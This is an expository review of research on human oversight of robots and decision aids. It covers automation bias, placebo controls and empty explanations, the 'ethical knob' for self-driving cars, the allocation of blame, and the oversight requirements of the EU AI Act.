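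Results from similar tasks are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues found the same shift towards agreement in two earlier experiments. They also cite a study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more information led people to reject less of the wrong advice and made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. But Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found that telling people in advance which factors a decision aid used helped them avoid ship collisions. They did better because they followed the aid more, which helps as long as the aid is usually right.

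Most of these participants were students, and professionals may examine a display more critically. Tatasciore and colleagues report that studies with experts in realistic tasks, including ship navigation, have generally supported transparency. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 professional navigators. But better overall performance could again come mainly from accepting more right advice, so studies with experts also need to report how much wrong advice people rejected.

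### When seeing the workings hides a mistake

More detail can even make a mistake harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some saw how the model calculated each price, including the $350,000 it added for every bathroom. Others saw only the prediction, which was the same for both groups.

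The researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the calculation corrected this price less than people who could not. They also made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

People who saw the calculation for a simple version of the model, based only on bathrooms and floor area, were the best at predicting what price it would give, but understanding how it worked did not make them more likely to notice when it was wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted them from the apartment itself, where the odd combination of rooms was easy to see.

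A trade-off display could have the same effect. An operator busy comparing 0.2 collisions with 0.4 might not notice on the camera feed that someone has left a ladder across the corridor. However, the experiments used only one statistical model and untrained people, so they show that this can happen but not how often it would happen with robots.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most successful remedy was a warning about unusual cases. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warned people in red text that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People then corrected the model's price more, and those who saw the calculation no longer did significantly worse than those who did not.

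Operators can read a warning quickly, but the software has to recognise the unusual case first. In the experiment, the researchers knew which apartments to flag. A robot could flag a corridor with far more obstacles than it normally encounters, but it could not flag boxes that are missing from its map. Operators would also learn to ignore the warnings if many of them were false.

Another possible remedy is to make operators decide before they see the machine's answer. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate all the prices before they saw the model. In that experiment, seeing the model's calculation no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes. This is only indirect evidence that deciding first helps, because it comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. In the first two experiments, for example, people could see their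 guess of the model's prediction when they gave a final price, while in the third they could see their own earlier estimate.

More recent evidence suggests that deciding first is not enough. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants predicted hiring decisions, then saw an AI recommendation with no, brief or extensive reasoning, and could change their answer. They earned money for being right both times, so they had reason to think about their first answer. Even so, according to the title, the reasoning increased trust and crowded out knowledge that only the people had. Likewise, an operator who knows about a meeting missing from the robot's software might choose the right route, then abandon it after reading a convincing explanation.

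Deciding before seeing the recommendation also takes time. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study needed about 14 seconds to choose a vehicle without advice, and 11 or 12 with it. Someone who chose alone and then reviewed the recommendation could need 14 to 25 seconds. An operator with several robots could hardly do this for every plan, but might manage it for the few that could cause serious harm.

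Showing how confident the software is can change how often people accept its advice without making them better judges of it. Half of Tatasciore and colleagues' participants also saw whether the software was "somewhat" confident, which meant it was right 60 percent of the time, or "highly" confident, which meant 90 percent. This had no overall effect on accuracy, time or workload:

| Software's confidence | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ |
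|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 1.87 |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 1.80 |

Operators most often missed the software's mistakes when its confidence was highest. Checking confident advice less is still reasonable, since that advice is usually right.

Operators do not seem to benefit from choosing how much detail they see. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), people could switch to the fuller display, and did so in 41 percent of missions. They switched more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would have more serious consequences, and having the choice did not improve their accuracy. Always showing the fuller display did not improve accuracy in these two studies either, although it made decisions faster. When the researchers pooled their experiments with this task, the fuller display did improve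 accuracy and reduce workload.

Reminding people to be careful was no more effective. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the software reminded participants to take their time and check the display whenever they seemed to trust the advice too much or too little. The reminders did not make their decisions more accurate, but a fuller display did. The reminders may have failed because, unlike the warning about bedrooms and bathrooms, they did not specify what to look for.

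Some remedies address the opposite mistake, in which operators interfere with a robot that is working properly. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), a visual alert reduced unnecessary human intervention in an automated vehicle. But such an alert improves oversight only if the operator still intervenes when necessary.

### When mistakes are rare

In these experiments with unmanned vehicles, the software was wrong in 25 to 38 percent of cases, and participants had to respond to each recommendation. An operator in an office building would probably see far fewer mistakes, and the robot might carry out its plans without asking. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about errors of omission, where the operator never looks at the plan.

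Rare mistakes also make careful checking less rewarding. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 plans and 10 are wrong. Operator A would reject 8 of the wrong plans and 99 of the right ones, so only about one rejection in 13 would be justified. After a few weeks of this, most operators would probably become less suspicious and start to behave like Operator B.

Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues that supports this concern. Before each set of missions, the experimenters told participants how reliable the software was. A fuller display helped participants reject wrong advice when the software was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable.

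An organisation could test how well its operators catch wrong plans by occasionally inserting one that it knows to be wrong. At 50 plans a day and one natural mistake per 100 plans, it would take 40 working days to see how an operator handles 20 mistakes, even if someone identified all of them afterwards. Inserting wrong plans would give an answer sooner, but the software would have to stop any that the operator approved. The inserted plans would also have to be rare, because an operator who sees a wrong plan every hour will be more alert than one who sees one every other day.

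## When a control only feels like control

A *placebo control* has no effect on the system but may make its user feel in charge. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the buttons at many pedestrian crossings have no effect, and your office thermostat probably has none either. A slider on a robot's dashboard can become a placebo by accident, for instance after a software update. Operators in a study by Clare and colleagues felt more confident with flexible controls but did not get significantly better results, so feeling in charge doesn't reliably show that a control works.

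### A slider that shuffled the feed

*The illusion of control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018) examined placebo controls on social media, where users can rarely check whether a setting works. In an interview study and a matching online study, Twitter users browsed a feed ten posts at a time. In some versions a slider selected posts by popularity, and in others it showed random posts.

People were more satisfied with a slider than without one, whether or not it worked. The placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

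People often blamed themselves when the feed did not match their expectations, even if the slider was random. This is the more worrying result for oversight. If an operator tells a robot to keep its distance, sees it brush past someone, and thinks "I must have set it wrong", they will just move the slider again instead of reporting a fault, as they would if they suspected the slider.

Giving people controls does not always satisfy them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the existing controls on social media made little difference to users' satisfaction, and that users often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past posts they did not want. *Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020) reports other experiments in which letting people appeal against moderation decisions did not make the platform seem fairer, more trustworthy or more accountable.

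### A larger study with a smaller effect

The slider might have raised satisfaction for reasons other than a false sense of control. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, again including Vaccaro, tested four explanations in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025). People might expect the slider to improve the feed and judge it accordingly. They might enjoy clicking, or like having the option of control even if they never use it. Or a random feed might be more interesting than a chronological one, in which case the "placebo" would have made the feed better.

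The researchers assigned 762 American adults to five groups, and each person browsed a feed for 60 seconds.

| Control | Order of the feed before any change | People | Share who used the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Newest first | 66 | – |
| None | Random | 66 | – |
| Working popularity slider | Newest first | 254 | 32% |
| Placebo slider | Newest first | 226 | 28% |
| Button that swaps the first two threads | Newest first | 150 | 29% |

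The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the earlier study. This largest difference was between the working slider and the random feed without a control, so the average effect of the placebo slider was even smaller.

Most people never touched the slider, so the averages understate its effect. Among those who used the placebo, the estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8 to 12 percent, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. The working slider did no better. Using it multiplied the odds of a high rating for control by about 1.3, compared with 1.5 for the placebo. Both estimates are uncertain enough that there may be no effect. People also chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers' statistical adjustments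 missed.

Neither the swap button nor the random order made people noticeably more satisfied, which counts against clicking and randomness as explanations. An explanation based on people's expectations fits the results best, but Hsu and colleagues did not measure expectations directly, because asking people what they expect can change what they expect.

People may have had little reason to care about a feed they browsed for a minute in the middle of a half-hour survey. But a follow-up with 123 Twitter users, who browsed their own feeds, also found little effect on average. In that group, people who had a slider but didn't use it felt more in control than people without one, yet were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that "I felt in control" can mean either that a person could have changed the feed or that they did change it.

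The earlier study may have found a larger effect because participants saw only ten posts at a time. They had to move the slider to see others, so even the random slider, intended as a placebo, was useful. In the later study, people could keep scrolling to see more posts.

The large boost in satisfaction therefore looks doubtful. There is still some evidence that using a dead slider makes people feel slightly more in control, but no sign that a working slider does so more than a dead one does, so the two could not have been distinguished with a questionnaire about felt control.

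### Does choosing create the illusion?

The idea that choice by itself makes people overestimate their control goes back to the psychologist Ellen Langer. In 1975 she reported that people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who had been given one. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post, cites four experiments from 1995 that tried to replicate this finding, and concludes that the effect is less robust than Langer implied.

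*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports a much larger test, with 17 experiments and 10,825 participants. In one experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on a number from one to six. They bet 21 cents on average whether they chose the number or received a random one. In another, people picked one of four chocolates that looked identical, or received one at random. Choosing did not make them expect to enjoy the chocolate more, or enjoy it more when they ate it.

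Choice rarely made people more optimistic unless it improved their chances. In the few exceptions, some people already believed that one option was better. Suppose 30 out of 100 people think the middle of three lottery tickets is lucky. If everyone chooses, all 30 take that ticket and feel optimistic. If the experimenters hand out tickets at random, only about 10 of the 30 get it. The choosers are more optimistic on average, but choosing does not change what anyone believes.

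Klusowski and colleagues offer other explanations for Langer's result. Langer's tickets showed things like football players, so people may have kept a ticket because they liked the player. They may also have feared regretting the sale if the ticket won.

These results are compatible with a small placebo effect from sliders. Nobody told the lottery players that choosing would help them, whereas a slider labeled "popularity" or "safety" implies that moving it will change the outcome. This suggests that designers should worry less about moving a slider and more about what its label leads operators to expect.

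### False promises and empty reasons

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested such a promise without giving people any control. They told participants that an AI would read their stress levels through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to help them do well, but there was no AI. In the second of two experiments, they analysed results from 75 people who each attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed help and 40 without it.

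| Out of 40 puzzles | Without AI | With the imaginary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to solve | 21.1 | 24.4 |
| Solved | 24.3 | 24.5 |

When promised AI help, people expected to solve about three more puzzles, but the promise had no measurable effect on the number they solved. After finishing, they still rated their performance higher with the imaginary AI. Those who expected to improve the most tended to improve more, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and does not show that expecting to do better helped.

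Explanations can be placebos too. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues asked 30 people to use an app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, and another got real ones, such as that the app used age, weight and height to calculate how many calories the mother needed. The third got *placebic explanations*, which have the form of a reason but contain no information, such as that the app needed these details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

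| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it reached its results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The placebic, or empty, explanations worked about as well as the real ones, and slightly more people felt they had understood the app after getting an empty one. All four people who chose the salad after a placebic explanation said they had put the algorithm's advice above the mother's preferences because they wanted the best result for her.

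The groups were very small, and a difference of four salads to none between two groups of ten would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. The placebic text also had some content, since it told people, without giving a reason, that they would get the best result by following the recommendation. And the salad was not clearly a mistake, since the mother was willing to eat it if avoiding it would affect her diet too much.

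A robot's dashboard could easily display the sentence "The robot chose this route because it has the best overall score." This is true of every route a planner picks, so it cannot help an operator spot a bad one. Sukkerd and colleagues compared their explanations only with no explanation. A group given placebic explanations, which are worded like reasons but contain no useful information, would have shown how much of the benefit came from the content. Eiband and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for future studies.

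### What changes when the system is a robot

None of these studies used robot operators. Controls that do nothing should sometimes be easier to spot on a robot, because people can watch it move, whereas popularity is much harder to judge from a screen of posts. If an operator lowers the speed and the robot doesn't slow down, one trip is enough to show that something is wrong.

This helps only if the operator checks, and people who believe a system works as promised may not check. In another of Kosch and colleagues' experiments, participants were told that an AI would make word puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. They could have tested this by watching whether the words got shorter after a mistake. They still rated the puzzles as more responsive to their performance than the group without the supposed AI did, even though both groups received the same puzzles in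 random order.

Operators may also fail to notice that a control has no effect when the robot does what they want anyway. *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (2019) describes an experiment in which two people shared control of one virtual body and reached for targets with its arm. When both had the same target, people felt some control over the arm even when they had none, probably because it went where they meant it to go. But they noticed when it moved against their will or at an unexpected speed. An operator who turns up "safety" on a robot that was already going to take the safe route could get the same false impression of control.

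A working slider like OBJUST's may change nothing over much of its range, so an unchanged route is not evidence of a fault. An operator used to this will have little reason to be suspicious when the slider stops working.

It is hardest to tell whether a control works when the risk is rare. Suppose a delivery robot has a collision once in every 1,000 trips, and the operator moves a slider that should halve this rate. Over the next 1,000 trips, the chance of seeing no collisions is about 61 percent if the slider works and 37 percent if it has no effect, so a clean record is only weak evidence that it works. Even an operator who knew the old collision rate exactly would need about 20,000 trips to tell the difference with reasonable confidence, which would take 400 working days at 50 trips a day. By then, the robot would have had about 10 collisions if the slider worked and about 20 if it didn't.

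A visible side effect could make matters worse. If the "safety" slider makes the robot drive more slowly but does nothing to stop it from cutting corners, the operator sees a robot that looks more careful and may assume that the risk has fallen. The operator may then watch the robot less closely. *The placebo effect of human augmentation* found that people took more risks when they expected a technology to improve their thinking, although nobody in that experiment was supervising a robot.

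Robot operators also differ from the participants in these studies in ways that could weaken a placebo effect. They use the same controls for months instead of a minute, and they must deal with the consequences when a robot misbehaves. But fewer than a third of participants in Hsu and colleagues' main experiment touched their slider, while operators supervising a robot team may change priorities dozens of times per mission. If the effect occurs mainly in people who use a control, it could be more common among operators.

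Feelings of control can also be misleading in the opposite direction. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), people operated a robot that combined their commands with its own. When the robot had more autonomy, they performed the task better but felt less in control.

Making a control's effects easy to check may help. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people compare three sets of controls for a social media feed. The participants' experience depended less on how many controls they had than on whether they could verify what a control had done and repair the result. Operators cannot verify a change in how a robot handles rare risks by watching it, so the equivalent would be a measured response curve showing how the robot's behavior changes with the control's setting.

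### An experiment with a disconnected slider

To separate real from apparent control, researchers would need to compare operators who have a working slider, a disconnected slider or no slider. The robots in the last two groups should use the same default weights. Any difference between those two groups must come from the slider's effect on the operators, such as making them more attentive or confident. Comparing the working and disconnected sliders would show what the connection to the robot adds.

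Following Hsu and colleagues' distinction, researchers should measure felt control by asking operators separately whether they could have changed the robot's behaviour and whether they think they did. These questions should come only at the end, so they don't prompt people to test the slider. Researchers should also measure the robot's results and how many wrong plans operators catch. In a simulator, they can calculate each plan's true risk from the complete map instead of waiting for rare collisions.

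Every group should receive the same planted mistakes, including plans with the wrong priorities and plans based on wrong facts. A slider can correct only the wrong priorities, so if operators who had a slider also caught more factual mistakes, that would suggest that having it made them more alert.

The following results are made up, but they show how researchers could read such an experiment:

| | No slider | Disconnected slider | Working slider |
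|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Expected collisions per 100 trips | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Wrong plans rejected | 50% | 58% | 60% |

Here only the working slider reduces collisions, so the whole reduction comes from real control. Operators become 10 percentage points better at rejecting wrong plans with the working slider, but they also become 8 points better with the disconnected one. Those 8 points would still be worth having, and a designer might get them without deceiving anyone by asking operators to state their priorities before each mission. Operators rate their feeling of control almost the same with both sliders, so the ratings could not show which one was connected.

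Such an experiment would need far more people than the ten per group in Clare and colleagues' study. Suppose each operator reviews 20 wrong plans, and operators' underlying ability to catch them varies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Each group would then need about 55 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Detecting a 2-point difference, like the one between the two sliders in the table, would take about 25 times as many.

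The experiment would also involve deceiving people, so researchers should run it in a simulator, where a slider that does nothing cannot hurt anyone. Kosch and colleagues told their participants the truth afterwards and let them withdraw their data, and researchers could do the same here.

No known experiment of this kind has used robot operators, although one may exist. Clare and colleagues' experiment did not include the disconnected control. Hsu and colleagues tested all three conditions, but they studied a social media feed, where users have no wrong plans to catch.

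An organisation that uses robots could run a simpler test without deceiving anyone. It could tell operators that the slider will be disconnected in half of 20 simulated sessions, and ask them after each session whether it was working. An operator who was only guessing would have about a 2 percent chance of getting 15 or more right. Operators who cannot detect a disconnected slider when they are looking for one are unlikely to notice one during an ordinary shift.

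## Who chooses the values shown, and who answers for the setting

Operators can only adjust what the designers put on the screen. Designers decide which objectives get a control, how to measure each one and what stays fixed. For example, Mousa and colleagues gave their walking robot three adjustable weights but did not let the operator adjust the terms for foot movement and posture.

Designers often have good reasons to set limits that operators can't adjust. If a weighted sum treats entering an occupied bedroom as equal to ten minutes of delay, the robot will enter whenever doing so saves more than ten minutes. An operator who thinks the robot should never do this can increase the weight, but only a fixed limit rules it out. The dashboard should still list the fixed limits and who set them, so that the operator knows whom to ask for a change.

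### What a privacy score leaves out

Wohlrab and colleagues' delivery robot scores privacy only by the types of room it enters. Ghent University and Politecnico di Milano's *HRI Value Compass*, a web tool that helps researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) identify the values at stake in a project, lists five topics under privacy:

| Topic | Concern | What room type captures |
|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | The robot's constant presence intrudes on private spaces | Part of it |
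| Consent | The robot intrudes on bystanders who have not agreed to it | Nothing |
| Profiling | The robot collects a lot of data or protects it poorly | Nothing |
| Access | People may be unable to see the data it has collected | Nothing |
| Transparency | People may not know what it can monitor | Nothing |

The score is incomplete even for intimacy, because the planner scores each trip separately and counts a robot's fortieth visit to an office in one day the same as its first.

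Adding four more sliders would not solve this. A robot's route has no effect on whether people can see the data it holds about them, so the organisation has to decide this once for all trips. Consent is also a poor fit for a slider, because giving consent a weight would let the robot ignore someone's refusal if doing so saved enough time.

Privacy is only one of the eight values in the Compass. The others are agency, autonomy, connectedness, dignity, equity, virtue and welfare, and together they cover 26 topics. Safety is one topic under welfare. Some topics would be very hard to express as a number for a planner, such as whether people find it humiliating to deal with a robot instead of a person.

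The list itself reflects its compilers' choices. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) compiled it for *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* by reviewing 43 publications on robots in healthcare, education and homes, then consulting two focus groups of technology ethics experts. Their initial list had only three topics under privacy. It put access to data under "empowerment" and transparency under "truth", but they moved both to privacy in the final version. A designer who built a privacy score from the initial list would have measured something different from one who used the final list.

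All 43 publications came from North America or Western Europe, so the list may miss concerns that matter more elsewhere. Abbo and colleagues also excluded service and transport robots, which would probably rule out the office delivery robot. The Compass is therefore more useful for finding what a dashboard has left out than for proving that the dashboard is complete.

### A knob for self-driving cars

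The person who sets the values may also benefit from the setting. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) consider a self-driving car whose passenger decides in advance how much their own life counts against other people's in an unavoidable fatal accident.

The simplest version has three settings. The egoistic setting always protects the passenger, the altruistic one always protects people outside the car, and the impartial one minimises the number of deaths. The knob has no effect when the passenger is not in danger. For example, if the car must either hit several pedestrians or swerve into one passer-by, it swerves at every setting.

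Real accidents involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. If the passenger's life has a weight of x, the other person's has a weight of 1 − x. Suppose swerving would kill the passenger with probability p, and staying on course would kill a pedestrian with probability q. The car compares

x · p (swerving) with (1 − x) · q (staying on course)

and takes the option with the lower result.

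| Passenger's weight | Risk to passenger if the car swerves | Risk to pedestrian if it stays on course | Swerving | Staying | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.35 | swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | stays on course |
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | swerves |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | stays on course |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.020 | 0.01 | stays on course |

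The two sides are equal when x is q/(p + q). In the first two rows that value is about 0.58, so a passenger who moves the knob from 0.5 to 0.6 changes who is likely to die. In the last row it is 0.98, so the same move changes nothing. The passenger cannot know beforehand which kind of accident will happen.

The result also depends on the car's risk estimates. If the pedestrian's true risk is 90 percent but the software estimates 70 percent, a car with the knob at 0.6 stays on course, even though the passenger's weights would have made it swerve if the estimate had been correct.

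The designers also still choose the car's decision rule, which the passenger cannot change with the knob. Suppose staying on course has a 90 percent chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving has a 60 percent chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car that minimises expected deaths stays on course, because that gives 0.9 expected deaths rather than 1.8. Leben has proposed a rule, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, that minimises the harm to whoever is worst off. A car using it would swerve, because the highest risk anyone then faces is 60 percent rather than 90. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Someone who did not know which of the four people they would be would have a 45 percent chance of dying if the car swerved and a 22.5 percent chance if it didn't.

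### The case for the knob

Contissa and colleagues argue mainly from law. Many legal systems have a defence called the state of necessity, which excuses people who harm someone else to escape a serious danger they did not create, if the harm is proportionate. It may protect a driver who stays on course to save their own life. The defence is doubtful for a programmer who made the same choice months earlier and was in no danger. With the knob, the person at risk makes the choice, as a driver would.

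They also argue that both alternatives could turn out badly. If the law made every car impartial, many people might refuse to use self-driving cars and lose their safety benefits. In surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, most participants wanted other people to have cars that minimised deaths but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers. If manufacturers chose the setting, they would have a commercial reason to favour passengers, who buy or hire the car. A knob would also let people change the setting, for example when they have a child on board.

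### Risks that bystanders did not choose

Pedestrians bear the risk of a passenger's setting but have no say in it. Gogoll and Müller argue that personal settings would lead to results society does not want, and that a compulsory setting that minimises harm is in everyone's interest.

For example, suppose someone is equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian in the accident in the table's last row. Their chance of dying is 50 percent if everyone sets the knob to 0.99 and 1 percent if everyone chooses the impartial setting. But each passenger can reduce their own risk from 2 percent to zero by choosing the selfish setting, so people acting separately may all end up in more danger.

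Contissa and colleagues reply that passengers who choose selfish settings should pay higher insurance premiums or get more limited cover, and might owe damages even when the necessity defence protects them from punishment. This would discourage some people, but wealthy passengers could afford to pay, and compensation would not help a pedestrian who had been killed.

Their better reply is to limit selfishness by law. Regulators or courts would decide how far the knob may turn, and a manufacturer that allowed an illegal setting would share the liability. This protects pedestrians before an accident. But it concedes much of the objection, since passengers would choose only within a range someone else had set for everyone.

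Pedestrians do not choose the manufacturer's setting either, as defenders of the knob could point out. This is an argument for giving pedestrians a say in both cases.

An office delivery robot raises a milder version of the same problem. The operator may sit safely at a desk and have delivery times to meet, while people in the corridors risk being hit. The organisation could agree with the people who work in the office on a maximum collision risk and a list of forbidden rooms, and let the operator set the remaining trade-offs.

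### What an operator needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for effective oversight, which they take to be mainly about reducing risk. The overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects; *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help; *self-control*, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out; and *fitting intentions*, the desire to reduce risks while giving due weight to other people's interests.

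How much of each of the four is enough depends on the job. Someone who reviews software's advice on university applications may only need the power to overrule it, while someone working next to a factory robot may need a stop button.

| Condition | What a dashboard can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A slider that changes the robot's behaviour | A way to reject a plan or stop the robot, and enough time to use it |
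| Epistemic access | The trade-off, the alternatives and tested effects of each control | Training, and a view of the building that does not rely on the robot's map |
| Self-control | Fewer distractions and a manageable number of alerts | Rest, reasonable shifts and a job that keeps people attentive |
| Fitting intentions | Very little | Suitable staff, and incentives that do not punish caution |

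A slider that does nothing gives the operator no causal power. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option", and their examples include broken stop buttons and workplaces where others routinely ignore what the person does. An unattractive option still gives causal power. An operator who can stop a robot only by halting the whole production line has the power to stop it, although a manager who complains about every halt makes the operator less likely to use that power.

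The last two conditions depend mostly on how the operator's work is arranged. If supervising a fleet is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the operator lacks self-control in this sense, however good the screen is. Intentions can suffer when one person has two conflicting jobs. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. An operator who has to deliver parcels quickly and also keep the robot from rushing faces a similar conflict.

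*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that interface designers may not be able to prevent people with bad or conflicting intentions from overseeing poorly, but that motivating and satisfying work could make appropriate intentions more likely. That is plausible, but a more pleasant screen would hardly offset the incentive created by a bonus that depends only on speed.

### Blame without control

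Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible. An operator who lacked the power to prevent an accident, or could not have known how, was therefore not responsible for preventing it, though people may still blame the operator.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

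A trade-off control can make this worse because it leaves evidence of a choice. In OBJUST's two-route example, the robot takes the route with more collisions whenever the weight on collisions is below about 0.37. Suppose an operator lowers the weight from 0.3 to 0.2, and an hour later the robot hits someone on that route. A log of slider positions would make the operator look at fault, although the robot would have taken the same route at the old setting.

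The ethical knob is also designed to shift responsibility. Contissa and colleagues note that passengers would become responsible for the basic moral choice, while manufacturers would take on almost no liability beyond what they have for ordinary cars. They see this as an advantage because it could help bring self-driving cars to market. But the manufacturer would still have chosen the rule, the knob's range and the software that estimates the risks. A passenger should not have to answer for a wrong estimate just because they set the knob.

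A better log can help investigators assign responsibility correctly. In the two-route case, it would show that the robot took the same route at the old and new settings, so the operator's change made no difference. It would also show that the robot would have taken the other route at a weight of 0.4. Investigators could then ask whether the dashboard had made this clear and whether the operator had time to act on it.

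The log also needs the default weights, the permitted range and the names of the people who approved them, so that decisions can be traced back to designers and managers. It should record the software version, the latest test of each control and the number of robots the operator was supervising. If managers knew that an update had disconnected the safety slider but kept the robot in service, the log would provide evidence of their responsibility. Sterz and colleagues' account allows for such shared responsibility, since several people can have the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent the same harm.

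Logs can still be unfair to operators, because software easily records their every click but not the meeting where managers decided to give each of them twice as many robots. Sterz and colleagues also warn that people who have to file a report after overruling a system may avoid overruling it when they lack a good explanation. Automatically recording both accepted and rejected plans would at least keep rejection from requiring more paperwork than acceptance.

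### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out. These measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

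This duty does not yet apply to robots, and it will never apply directly to many of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and put machinery, which includes many robots, under separate rules. The Commission must now add requirements to the EU's machinery law that reflect those in the AI Act, including the requirements on oversight.

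| High-risk AI in | Source of the oversight duty | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery, such as many industrial robots | New requirements in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Certain other regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | Article 14 directly | From 2 August 2028 |
| Uses on a separate list, such as some kinds of biometric identification | Article 14 directly | From 2 December 2027 |

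The examples of other products come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A patrol robot that identifies people by their faces could fall into the last group because of its use, even though it is also a machine.

Under the amended Act, a high-risk robot that reaches the market before its compliance date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

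Not every robot contains a high-risk system. To be high-risk, AI in a regulated product must be a safety component or the product itself, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a vision system that detects people near an industrial robot and slows or stops the robot. The system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries.

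It is less clear whether the software behind a trade-off slider counts as a safety component. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, optimising for a user's preferences is not in itself a safety function, but AI also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. One example is software that makes a gas appliance more efficient but could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide if it malfunctioned. By the same reasoning, a slider that chooses between two equally safe routes would probably not qualify, while one that can make a robot drive too fast near people might. The draft predates the change for machinery, but the amended Act keeps this test.

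### Could a dashboard meet the duty?

Article 14 lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. A dashboard with only a trade-off display and a trade-off control would help with some of them:

| The person must be able to | Contribution of the dashboard |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong | Partial: predictions, uncertainty and tested effects of the controls |
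| Stay aware of automation bias | Partial: a reminder, or a record of past mistakes |
| Interpret the output correctly | Substantial, if the explanation is faithful |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Partial: new weights may produce a different plan |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts safely | None |

A dashboard alone would not be enough for most robots that can hurt people. Setting "safety" to its maximum does not stop the robot, and the planner may choose the same route again. The operator also needs a button to reject the plan and another to stop the robot.

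Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 26 of the Act also requires the organisation to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A dashboard can't give an operator the authority to delay a delivery, so the organisation has to.

Meeting the legal duty may still leave gaps in oversight. A reminder about automation bias might satisfy the second item on the list without making decisions more accurate, as in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list mentions a system's output but not its input, which for the delivery robot includes the map. The duty to explain the system's limits may cover an outdated map, but Article 14 does not specifically require the dashboard to show the date of the map's last update.
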